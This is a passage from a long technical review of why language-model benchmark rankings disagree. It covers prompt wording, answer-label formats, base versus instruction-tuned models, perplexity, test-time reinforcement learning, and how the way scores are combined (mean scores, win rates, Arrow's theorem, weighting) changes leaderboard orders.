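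Preparing all 61 models equally halves the number of flipped pairs, but equal preparation can help much less with a shortlist. For a buyer whose candidates all have 7 to 8 billion parameters, it would take a good deal of work and only reduce flipped pairs from 41 in 100 to 36.

### Performance as released and after adaptation

Training also changes what the ranking measures, from how well a model does as released to how well it does after adaptation to the task. Both rankings can be right. A model that fails NQ-Open because it doesn't give short answers will have the same problem when someone uses it without adapting it.

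A company might want a model to answer questions about its insurance policies. If it plans to train the model on several thousand past conversations, a ranking of models after training is the better guide, because a weakness that training would remove shouldn't count against a candidate. If it plans to write a prompt and start using the model the same week, it needs to know which model works best with that prompt. Zhang and colleagues accept this distinction and present train-before-test as an addition to direct evaluation, which they still recommend for judging whether a model is ready to use.

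They are less willing to accept that a buyer can avoid the conflicts by choosing the benchmark closest to the intended task. They reply that benchmarks that are supposed to test the same skill disagree under direct evaluation, that no benchmark matches an application exactly, and that companies often adapt their models anyway. The first two points apply to any buyer, but the third applies only to buyers who will adapt the model.

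The computing required is a more practical objection. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 hours on H100 chips training their models, against about 400 hours testing them. Preparing and testing the models on one benchmark therefore takes about as much computing as testing them directly on 25. Low-rank adapters should narrow the gap, since those researchers adjusted every parameter and included models with up to 70 billion. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra computing is worthwhile because rankings agree better after training, so fewer benchmarks are enough. This is plausible for models of very unequal ability, but on a shortlist of similar models, a single benchmark would leave much of the order uncertain even after training.

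Many newer benchmarks also come without training questions, and Zhang and colleagues urge their creators to supply some. A follow-up study instead tries reinforcement learning at test time. Closed models are a harder problem because some companies don't easily let customers train them. Zhang and colleagues blame the companies and argue that demand for this kind of evaluation would give them a reason to allow training. That may be a fair answer for the research field, but a buyer choosing between two closed models this month can only test them as they are.

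### Changing only the wording

Anyone who can use a model can change the prompt. If rewording the questions without changing their meaning changes the ranking, then at least part of the ranking depended on the wording.

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tried this with seven small instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on eight tasks, including finding rhymes, spotting sarcasm and judging what caused an event. For each question, they picked 20 rewordings from an existing hand-checked collection and shuffled any answer options. For example, one original question asks which of two words has more letters, and a reworded version asks which is longer.

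A model's accuracy with the original wording differed from its average across the rewordings by up to 15 points, and the direction depended on the model. On the rhyming task, a Llama model did worse with the original wording than its average across the rewordings, while a Qwen and a Gemma model did better. Such differences can easily reverse a ranking. With the original wording of the causal judgement task, a smaller Qwen model beat the one with 7 billion parameters, and the Gemma model with 1 billion parameters beat the one with 4 billion. Averaged over the rewordings, the larger model scored higher in both families. The task has only 146 questions, so chance may have helped the smaller models with the original wording.

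Adding more questions doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Jo and Wilson write a model's result on question i as

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + εᵢ

where θᵢ is its true performance on the question, s(xᵢ) is the effect of the wording and εᵢ is random error. Random errors tend to cancel over many questions. Wording effects would cancel too if every question had an independently chosen wording, but the same people usually write all the questions in a benchmark in the same style. If a model copes badly with that style, it loses points throughout, and a longer test only measures the loss more precisely. The faulty prompt for Paws-EN, which gave that benchmark a negative τ with almost every other, is an extreme case.

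Larger models seem less sensitive to prompt wording. In a small trial of only two tasks, Jo and Wilson tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, both from 2025. They found differences between wordings of up to about 8 points on film recommendations, and somewhat larger ones on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. But 8 points is more than enough to reverse the ranking of two close competitors if the wording affects them differently.

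### Changing the answer labels

Answer labels can give models a shortcut, and solved examples can make the problem worse. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) demonstrated this with a test that has no right answers. Each question is a string of random words with four random options, one of which the researchers arbitrarily call correct, so a model should score about 25%. They gave 13 models five examples per prompt and put the "correct" answer in the same position every time, such as C. The models picked up the pattern from the examples. Some scored above 95%, and none averaged below 40%.

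When the correct answers were in random positions, all the models scored around 25%, so a five-shot test with well-mixed answers should avoid this shortcut. But if the solved examples are unbalanced, models can score higher by using a pattern unrelated to the task.

Nowak and colleagues then replaced the letters with identical dashes and told the models to write out the whole answer, which a separate program matched to the most similar option. On the nonsense questions, eight of the 13 models now averaged about 25% even when the correct answer stayed in one position. Across five real benchmarks, the variance in a model's accuracy when the correct answers moved fell to about a third of its previous level on average.

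The effect on ranking agreement was mixed. GPQA's ranking moved closer to those of ARC, CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro. CommonsenseQA and MMLU-Pro agreed less with each other, and INCLUDE, a test in several languages, agreed less with the English benchmarks. Lower agreement doesn't necessarily mean the new format is worse. If scores on two tests both depend on skill with lettered options, that shared skill makes their rankings more alike than the subjects they test would justify, a danger Campbell and Fiske warned about.

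Nowak and colleagues take the rises in τ as a sign that reasoning tests rank models more similarly once the bias is removed, and the falls as real differences that the bias had hidden. Either explanation could be right, but together they would fit almost any result. Some of the rises and falls may also be chance, because with only 13 models, τ for two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.21.

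## Base models compared with their instruction-tuned versions

Answer format and prompt wording distort a ranking most when only some of the models have been trained on similar formats and wording. Any ranking that mixes base and instruction-tuned models has this problem, because instruction tuning trains a model to respond to requests. In the 61-model study, 888 of the 1,830 model pairs consist of one base model and one instruction-tuned model.

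The most informative of these pairs consist of a base model and its own instruction-tuned version. The two models share a design, a size and nearly all their training text, so a large difference in rank must come from the extra training or from how the test treats the effects of that training.

### Chat templates

An instruction-tuned model has been trained with its chat template, but a base model may not have been. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produce gibberish. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports a less obvious effect, in which the official template sharply lowered the mathematics scores of two Qwen2.5 base models but their answers were still readable.

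A tester could leave the chat template out for every model. *LLM DNA* (2025), which traces how models are related by comparing their responses, recommends this as the fairer option for lists that include both base and instruction-tuned models. Omitting the template made its method 1 to 3 points more accurate at identifying related models, but this is only indirect evidence that rankings would be fairer. It would also mean testing instruction-tuned models in a format their users rarely see.

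Zhang and colleagues tested each instruction-tuned model in two settings and kept the better result. This avoided the worst mismatches between model and test, but it gave those models an extra chance to score well, since base models were tested in only one setting.

### Scoring by letter or by full answer

The way a multiple-choice test is scored can also favour one kind of model. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) compared letter scoring, in which a model chooses among labels such as A to D, with full-answer scoring, which uses the probability of each answer's text.

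Letter scoring also requires the model to connect an answer to its label. Full-answer scoring became common with GPT-3 in 2020 because models of the time scored much better with it. As models improved, developers switched to letter scoring, often without changing the name of the test. By 2024, the published scores for Llama3-8B on "25-shot ARC-Challenge" included both 60.2% and 78.6%.

Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models both ways, with five solved examples in each prompt. Guessing would score about 25% on ARC-Challenge and 20% on CommonsenseQA.

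| Base model | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, full answer | CommonsenseQA, letter | CommonsenseQA, full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.7B | 26.6 | 44.6 | 20.5 | 62.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 20.2 | 73.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 59.2 | 74.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 73.9 | 69.9 |
| Llama3-70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 75.8 |

Falcon-7B beats Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA when scored by full answer, but does no better than guessing when scored by letter. In the published scores for all 15 models, switching the scoring method changes the order of 36 of the 105 pairs on CommonsenseQA. In 13 of those pairs, neither model beats guessing when scored by letter, while in the other 23 at least one does. On ARC-Challenge, only nine pairs change order.

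Models can learn to answer by letter during ordinary training. When one version of OLMo-7B answered MMLU questions by letter, it scored at chance until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its full-answer score was already informative before then. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each model both ways and keeping the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows the same rule.

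The rule was designed for base models, and instruction-tuned models respond differently to prompts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the MMLU score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but slightly lowered that of its base version, and no single prompt was best for both.

Even when a model writes out its answer, a tester can check whether an error comes from missing knowledge or the wrong format. *TCMQA* (2026), a benchmark of traditional Chinese medicine, records both the letter that the model writes within 16 tokens and the letter to which it gives the highest probability at the start of the same reply. If the most probable letter is right but the written one is wrong, the error is probably due to format rather than missing knowledge.

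### Siblings on the same test

Zhang and colleagues rank the 61 models on NQ-Open, the test that requires short written answers. Under direct evaluation, Gemma-2-9B ranks 1st and its instruction-tuned version ranks 17th. After both are trained on the task, they rank 1st and 2nd.

| Model | Base, as released | Instruction-tuned, as released | Base, after training | Instruction-tuned, after training |
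|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2 | 24 | 3 | 4 |
| Yi-6B | 8 | 41 | 19 | 21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 56 | 44 | 37 | 41 |
| Gemma-7B | 4 | 20 | 8 | 24 |

These positions are adjusted ranks. Zhang and colleagues wanted the chart to show only differences that chance can't explain, so they reordered models with statistically similar scores to make the NQ-Open order match the ARC-Challenge order as closely as possible. Gaps of two or three places therefore mean little, but gaps of 20 or 30 are much harder to dismiss.

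Across all 24 sibling pairs, the two models are on average about 12 places apart as released and under five after training. The base model is ahead in 18 pairs as released, probably because chat models tend to reply in full sentences, while NQ-Open accepts only the short answer. The six exceptions are all from the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2 generations, whose base models do unusually badly on this test.

Giving a base model and its instruction-tuned version equal training doesn't always bring their rankings closer. The two Gemma-7B models stay 16 places apart, and the gap between the two Qwen1.5-7B models grows from nine places to 13. Instruction tuning may have weakened these models in a way that a small amount of training can't reverse.

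Base models can also do better on GSM8K, another benchmark that requires written answers. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave each model 20 attempts per question and counted a question as solved if any attempt was right. With no examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% and the instruction-tuned version about 58%. With eight examples, the figures were 95.4% and 91.5%.

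The zero-shot gap may be partly due to a difference in sampling. Each base model started each of its 20 attempts with a different likely first word, which guarantees some variety, while the instruction-tuned models sampled freely. Munjal and colleagues leave a test with identical sampling to future work.

They also found that the program that marks the answers can matter as much as the model. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, the base version of Qwen3-14B outscored the instruction-tuned version by 10.8 points with the standard program, but by 0.8 with one that recognises more ways of writing the same answer. On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, the base model scored higher in six of eight pairs. But two unrelated base models have identical published scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories, so at least one of the base models' six leads may be due to a copying error.

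Other benchmarks favour instruction tuning. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tests what models know about how characteristics are distributed in real populations. In all six sibling pairs, the instruction-tuned model did at least as well as the base model. Therefore, no fixed correction, such as adding ten points to every base model's score, would make a list that mixes base and instruction-tuned models fair.

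### Ranking models by perplexity

Perplexity avoids answer formats altogether, because it measures only how well a model predicts ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues calculated it in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

Each p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next, and B is the length of the text in bytes (about one per English letter). A lower score is better. Models split text into tokens differently, so dividing by bytes makes their results comparable.

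The 2025 texts were 3,366 Wikipedia articles, 6,001 Stack Exchange questions and 44,384 scientific abstracts. To get the results after training, the researchers trained the models on part of each collection and tested them on another.

The paper excludes Gemma models because of a measurement fault. They need a special marker at the start of every input, but the test library omitted it when splitting long documents. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-7B scored 18.7 bits per byte on Wikipedia, compared with 1.07 for a tiny Pythia model. The main text mentions four excluded Gemma models, while the appendix lists all eight, so it is unclear whether the results cover 57 or 53 models.

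| Rankings compared | Average τ | Flipped pairs in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on two text collections, as released | 0.76 | 12 |
| Perplexity and a benchmark, both as released | 0.48 | 26 |
| Perplexity and a benchmark, both after training | 0.74 | 13 |
| Perplexity as released and a benchmark after training, base models | 0.78 | 11 |
| Perplexity as released and a benchmark after training, instruction-tuned models | 0.51 | 25 |

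As released, the models rank similarly on any two text collections but quite differently on a text collection and a benchmark. The disagreement is greatest for tests that require a particular kind of judgement. Perplexity on Wikipedia has a rank correlation (τ) of 0.78 with PIQA, where the model picks the more sensible way to do a practical task, but only 0.20 with WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. After training, the correlation with WiC rises to 0.71.

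For base models, perplexity before any task training predicts a model's rank on a benchmark after training about as well as its rank on another benchmark after training does. Perplexity predicts rank much less well for instruction-tuned models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to instruction tuning, which tends to raise benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting general text. In *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025), for example, Llama-2-7b had a standard perplexity of 12.7 on Wikipedia text, and its chat version had 17.0. Further training on question answering lowered the chat version's perplexity to between 15.4 and 15.9.

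If instruction tuning raised every model's perplexity equally, the order of the models would stay the same. The low τ suggests that some developers' methods impair text prediction more than others. When the published values are averaged by text collection, agreement is weakest for Stack Exchange (0.40, against 0.56 for the other two). That collection contains only questions, and a chat model may tend to answer a question rather than continue writing it.

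Part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.51 probably exists because the base models include GPT-2 and the smallest Pythia models, which are easy to place at the bottom of any ranking, while no instruction-tuned model in the study is that weak. A fairer comparison would limit the base models to those with an instruction-tuned version, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız (2025) found similar evidence in a small independent study, *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks*. They cut off sentences from scientific papers just before a technical term and checked how highly each model ranked the missing term. Perplexity tracked the results well for six base models but not for their chat versions. The base models also tended to do better on the test, though completing sentences is what they are trained to do.

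Perplexity can fail for base models too when they are all the same size. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by varying its training text and method. They then trained every version on several tasks, including five of the 24 benchmarks in Zhang and colleagues' study. The version with lower perplexity performed better in only 33% to 38% of pairs, which corresponds to a τ of about −0.3.

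This result is probably worse than a buyer would see in practice. Some of the 50 versions were trained partly to fill in gaps in text, which seems to help with later training but which ordinary perplexity doesn't measure. The result still suggests that much of the 0.78 comes from differences in scale. For these versions, few-shot scores on question-answering tasks were more reliable, correctly predicting the better one 70% to 77% of the time.

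### Reinforcement learning at test time

For benchmarks without suitable training questions, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, by Kun Wang and Reinhard Heckel (March 2026), replaces supervised training with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded replies more likely. It has two stages:

1. The model makes repeated attempts at a single question whose answer is known, and earns a reward for each correct reply. This teaches it the form of the task.
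2. The model makes 32 attempts at each test question without seeing the answer. The most common final answer stands in for the correct one, and every attempt that matches it earns a reward.

The second stage works only if the model's most common answer is usually sensible. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a medical diagnosis test with four possible conditions, a small Qwen model ended up answering "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

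Training on the test questions, even without their answers, could inflate scores. To check this, the researchers trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was almost the same.

Wang and Heckel used the method to compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, with versions of it trained further, mostly in step-by-step reasoning. In published results, these versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model went through the two stages, the lead almost vanished, and the base model beat several of the further-trained versions.

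A base model's zero-shot score can be misleading. A three-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.6% on MATH-500 as released, while a version trained with reinforcement learning scored 50.0%. After both stages, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%.

The gaps before alignment are less reliable than those after it, because Wang and Heckel took the earlier scores from other papers instead of rerunning the tests. The trained Llama model's score fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, which suggests the test conditions differed. The prompt could also account for some of the 27 points. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), the source of the base model's score, found that Qwen2.5-Math models answer well without a template, and that adding one can destroy an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

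Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are really gains in task familiarity. *Reasoning or Memorization?* suggests instead that the Qwen models had seen MATH-500 in training and that their gains came from recalling it better. Testing on a held-out half wouldn't reveal this, since a model could have memorised both halves. But Wang and Heckel found the same pattern on tests that include the 2025 AIME competition, which took place after these base models came out, so memorisation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

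Reinforcement learning may also teach more than format. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a Qwen2.5-Math model's accuracy and its share of replies with a correctly formatted final answer rose closely together. On some benchmarks, accuracy kept rising after that share had levelled off.

Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 are an exception. They were trained on that stronger model's worked solutions, and they kept a consistent lead over the base models after alignment, so the method doesn't make all related models look equal. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), a distilled model also clearly beat every other model tested, though under direct evaluation.

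Like supervised training, the two-stage method makes rankings more consistent. Across models from five families, the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA rose from 0.58 to 0.91.

Wang and Heckel object to supervised training mainly because the result depends on the data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 worked solutions from each of four collections, and its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Changing the single example used in their own method changed accuracy by less than one point. The dependence on data matters most for benchmarks without their own training set. However, these results are for one model, and a collection that raised or lowered every model's score equally would not change the ranking.

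The two-stage method is also faster than supervised training. On GSM8K with a small Qwen model, it took 6.6 times as long as direct evaluation, while supervised training took 32 times as long. The two-stage method doesn't suit programming tests, because correct programs can differ and a majority vote can't identify them.

### Using a mixed list

A zero-shot ranking that mixes base and instruction-tuned models shows which ones work with a particular prompt and scoring rule. This is useful to a company that will use a model in chat without further training, but most of the base models in the ranking aren't real candidates. The company would do better to compare only the instruction-tuned models, in the template its customers will use.

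The ranking can't show whether a base model or its instruction-tuned version has more knowledge, or which would be better after training. A base model may rank near the bottom only because it doesn't follow the answer format, and a chat model may rank below its base version only because its answers are too wordy for the scorer. A company that plans to train a model could use perplexity to drop much weaker base models, then train the few that remain on a sample of its own task. It should include their instruction-tuned versions in that trial, since the Gemma-7B pair shows that equal training doesn't always make the two versions interchangeable.

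Zhang and colleagues don't report benchmark agreement separately for base and instruction-tuned models, so it isn't clear how much of the overall disagreement between benchmarks comes from mixing the two. Mixing can't be the only cause, because benchmarks agreed even less on the order of the eight Pythia models, all of which are base models, than on the order of the full list.

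## Combining conflicting benchmarks into one ranking

A buyer can combine conflicting benchmarks into a single ranking instead of choosing among them, and most leaderboards already do this. But the order depends on which benchmarks go in, how the tester combines them, and sometimes which other models are in the ranking.

The simplest method is the mean score. If sᵢⱼ is the score of model i on benchmark j, and there are n benchmarks,

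mean score = (1/n) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, describe this as the unspoken convention of the field and propose voting rules in its place.

The mean win rate ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. It is the share of rivals that a model beats, averaged over the benchmarks. With m models on the list,

mean win rate = (1/n) Σⱼ (number of rivals that model i beats on benchmark j) / (m − 1)

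Liang, Mai and colleagues (2023) ranked models by win rate in *HELM Lite*, a smaller version of Stanford's HELM, because its tests use different units and an average of exact-match and translation scores is hard to interpret. They acknowledged that a win rate depends on which models are compared. A later leaderboard, Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025), reports mean scores.

Mean score and win rate can pick different winners. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on four benchmarks and trails by 10 on a fifth. B has the higher mean score, by 0.4 points, but A has a win rate of 0.8. The better choice depends on whether 10 points on the fifth benchmark are worth more than 2 points on each of the others, which the scores alone can't show. Standardising the scores puts the benchmarks on a common scale, but adding a model changes the standard deviations and therefore each benchmark's weight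 in the mean.

### Majorities that run in a circle

A tester could also compare the models two at a time and rank the one that leads on more benchmarks higher. This can fail to produce a ranking even with only three models and three benchmarks.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | A | B | C |
| Benchmark 2 | B | C | A |
| Benchmark 3 | C | A | B |

Model A can beat model B on benchmarks 1 and 3, while B beats model C on 1 and 2, and C beats A on 2 and 3. Whichever model the tester ranks first, another beats it on two of the three benchmarks. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same problem in elections in 1785.

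In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) found circular rankings in HELM's results for MMLU, though they were combining different measures on one test rather than different benchmarks. On formal logic questions, they compared three models by accuracy, speed and brevity. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on two of the three measures.

They found a circle of this kind in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, but only by searching through many combinations. Across a fixed collection of model and measure sets, majority comparison gave a consistent order 94% of the time. It did so 81% of the time with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, and 100% of the time with three measures of accuracy. Those accuracy measures differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow, so the 100% is weak evidence about three separate benchmarks,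 though it shows that circles need substantial disagreement.

### A winner changed by a weaker model

Ranking models by mean win rate can't produce a cycle, where A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, because each model gets a single number. But adding a third model can change the order of the other two, even if their own results stay the same.

Suppose three benchmarks rank model A above model B and two rank B above A, so A leads with a win rate of 0.6 to B's 0.4. Adding model C gives the order A, B, C on the first three benchmarks and B, C, A on the other two.

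| Model | Share of rivals beaten on the first three | Share of rivals beaten on the other two | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | (3 × 1 + 2 × 0)/5 = 0.6 |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | (3 × 0.5 + 2 × 1)/5 = 0.7 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | (3 × 0 + 2 × 0.5)/5 = 0.2 |

B now leads, although A still beats B on three of the five benchmarks. C behaves like a smaller version of B, with similar strengths but worse results than B on every benchmark. Developers often release a model in several sizes, so models like C are common, and a developer could raise its best model's win rate just by listing the smaller ones. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, because adding C doesn't change the averages of A and B.

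Gordienko and colleagues found a similar change when they ranked 15 models on world history questions. They averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and brevity, which gives the same order as a win rate. Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

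### Arrow's theorem

Better voting rules can't remove every such problem. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate the theorem with models as the candidates and benchmarks as the voters. The conditions are:

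- The rule accepts any combination of rankings and always returns a complete, consistent ranking.
- If every benchmark ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking.
- The overall order of x and y depends only on how each benchmark orders those two models.
- No single benchmark settles the overall order of every pair regardless of the others.

Majority comparison breaks the first condition when it runs in a circle. Mean win rate breaks the third, as model C showed.

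A group of benchmarks is decisive if the overall ranking must follow it whenever all its members agree about a pair. By the second condition, all the benchmarks together are decisive. Suppose a decisive group is split in two, and the benchmarks give the three rankings from the circle above: the first part ranks the models x y z, the second part ranks them z x y, and every benchmark outside the group ranks them y z x. Both parts rank x above y, so the overall ranking does too. It must therefore also rank x above z, or z above y. Only the first part ranks x above z, and only the second ranks z above y, so the overall ranking follows one part against all the other benchmarks. By the second and third conditions, that part is then decisive for every pair. Repeating the split eventually leaves one decisive benchmark, which the fourth condition forbids.

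The theorem matters less to a buyer than it may seem to. It covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't apply to mean scores. It also shows only that a rule must fail for some combination of rankings, which may never occur in practice. Gordienko and colleagues stress that benchmark results aren't arbitrary. For example, majority comparison among an odd number of measures always works if the models can be placed on one line, such as from small to large, so that each measure's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it on either side. This condition held for all 57 MMLU subjects in 41% of the settings the researchers tried.

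They also suggest what to do when majority comparison gives no full ranking. The tester first looks for a model that beats every other. If there is none, the tester finds the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and uses that group as a shortlist. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a collection of machine-learning experiments, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 more had a model that beat all the others, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist smaller than the original list.

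### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't measure how unstable real leaderboards are, so Zhang and Hardt set out to do so. They define diversity as the disagreement among a leaderboard's tasks, using Kendall's W:

diversity = 1 − W = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's total rank over the n tasks and the average total. Diversity is 0 if all the tasks rank the m models identically and close to 1 if many tasks rank them at random.

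Sensitivity is the largest change in the overall ranking that they can cause without changing the order of models on any task. For leaderboards that use mean scores, they do this by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. If a share α of the answers stays intact, a model's expected score becomes

αs + (1 − α)p

where s is the original score and p is the score on randomly labelled items. Since p is the same for every model, a 10-point lead simply shrinks to 10α points. The noise therefore has the same effect as giving the task less weight. A search program looks for the set of weights that changes the ranking most.

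Zhang and Hardt tested seven leaderboards of this kind, and these three show the range. They report flips as a share of all model pairs. The average ρ and the number of places are converted from their published values.

| Leaderboard | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Average ρ between tasks | Flipped pairs in 100, worst case | Largest move by one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 12 | 9 places |
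| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 11 | 62 places |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 54 | 85 places |

Diversity had a correlation of 0.96 with sensitivity when sensitivity was measured by the share of flipped pairs, and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest change in any one model's rank. No leaderboard did clearly better than a straight line between two artificial extremes, one with the same task repeated 100 times and the other with 100 random tasks.

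Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 of the Open LLM Leaderboard's thousands of models, and found almost no correlation between its six tasks. This is probably in part because selecting the top models removed much of the difference in general ability. Averaging the scores still ranks these models, but the ranking depends almost entirely on how much weight each task gets.

In the worst case, the search may randomise about 99% of a task's answers, which practically removes the task. If tasks disagree, removing most of them is bound to change the ranking, so some of the correlation follows from the definitions. But even with at least half of every task's answers intact, the search could reverse the order of 13 in 100 model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard and move one model about 45 places.

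For leaderboards that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt took the top fifth of the models and searched for the weaker models whose addition would change their order most. Across eleven leaderboards, sensitivity again rose with diversity, but the correlations were lower, at 0.61 for flipped pairs and 0.50 for the largest move. In over half of the leaderboards, at least one top model moved half the length of the list or more. Seven of the leaderboards rank image generators, and the top fifth of their 26 models is only about five, so moving half the length of the list means moving only two places.

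### Choosing what goes into the average

Even a single benchmark's score is an average over different kinds of question. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, point out that leaderboard rankings reflect the priorities of benchmark designers, which may not be the user's. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) introduces BenchHub, a tool that lets users change the mix of questions. It combines 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks and labels each item by subject, skill and whether it depends on a particular culture.

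The labels show that tests supposedly serving the same purpose cover very different mixes of subjects. Humanities and social science make up over half of the English MMLU but only about a quarter of the questions in Chatbot Arena. The Korean counterpart of MMLU is 76% science and technology, so a buyer who compares a model's English and Korean MMLU scores is comparing subjects as well as languages.

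The researchers ran 15 open models on about 33,000 of the English items. Of the 105 model pairs, 31 changed order between the science category and the art and sports category. Models with similar overall scores often had different strengths. Among pairs whose overall scores were within 5 points, the median gap was 1.2 points overall but 4.7 points within an average subject.

They then drew 100 tests of 1,000 questions for each of four question mixes: random, balanced by subject, in the proportions of Chatbot Arena, and in the proportions of MixEval, another general benchmark. A model's average English score varied by 3.4 points depending on the mix. About half of the comparisons between two mixes showed a statistically significant change in a model's typical rank, though with 100 draws from each mix, even a small change can be significant.

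The mix of benchmark items can also change which model a buyer would choose. For a legal chatbot, the researchers selected items that test legal knowledge, reasoning and free-form writing. On these, the smaller Qwen3-30B ranked first and Qwen3-Next-80B second, the reverse of their order on a general mix. That swap is hard to interpret without knowing the margin, but Gemma 3 12B also rose into the top five, and Qwen3-32B, third on the general mix, dropped out. The model that ranks first on the legal mix may not be better for real legal work, but the buyer has chosen the weights deliberately.

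### Counting similar benchmarks several times

When every benchmark has equal weight, skills tested by more benchmarks count more. If a list contains five tests of school mathematics and one of reading, mathematics counts five times as much as reading. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, tested how much such repetition matters, using 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they added four exact copies and ranked the models again.

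With a plain average of standardised scores, models moved by 5.9 places on average, although the copies contained no new information. Part of the reason is that developers had reported only about 10% of the possible scores, so one benchmark can make up much of a model's average. Lin and Lin reduced the movement in two steps. First, they put easy and hard benchmarks on one scale by fitting a curve to each:

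expected score = Φ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. With equal weights, this reduced the average movement to 1.9 places.

Second, they gave less weight to benchmarks with many close neighbours. A language model turns each benchmark's description into a list of numbers, and the distance d between two lists shows how different the descriptions are. A benchmark's weight is proportional to

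1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²)

where h sets how close two descriptions must be to count as neighbours. The sum includes the benchmark itself, at distance zero, so five identical entries with no other neighbours get a fifth of the normal weight each. The average movement fell to 0.6 places, though one model still moved 44.

This weighting can backfire when developers report different benchmarks. If a model has a score on the original benchmark but on none of its four copies, that skill gets a fifth of its proper weight for that model. When only a quarter of the models had scores on the copies, the weighted ranking shifted by 0.76 places, slightly more than the 0.68 for the unweighted ranking. Calculating the weights separately for each model, from the benchmarks it reports, reduced the shift to 0.15 places.

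Benchmarks with similar descriptions can also rank models differently. Under direct evaluation in the 61-model study, one of the two mathematics tests agreed more with a test of everyday common sense than with the other mathematics test. A rule based on descriptions could therefore reduce the weight of a test that adds useful information.

### The case for averaging

Despite these problems, averaging works well when benchmarks mostly agree. A strong general factor affects all the scores in the same direction, while chance and the peculiarities of each benchmark partly cancel out. If any two benchmarks correlate at r, the averages of two separate sets of k benchmarks correlate at

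R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This assumes that the benchmarks have only general ability in common. The table uses the earlier one-factor example, with r = 0.73 across all models. It shows how many pairs of models in 100 two buyers could expect to find flipped between their rankings if they used different benchmarks.

| Spread of general ability | One benchmark each | Average of 5 each | Average of 20 each |
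|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 24 | 12 | 6 |
| Half as wide | 37 | 22 | 12 |
| A quarter as wide | 45 | 35 | 22 |

Averaging five benchmarks halves the number of flips across a broad list, which is about the same improvement as training all 61 models on each task before testing. On a shortlist with half the spread in ability, a buyer needs four times as many benchmarks for the same reliability. The benchmarks also have to be independent. In a simulation by Lin and Lin, adding new measurements of a skill made ability estimates more accurate, but adding copies of existing measurements didn't help.

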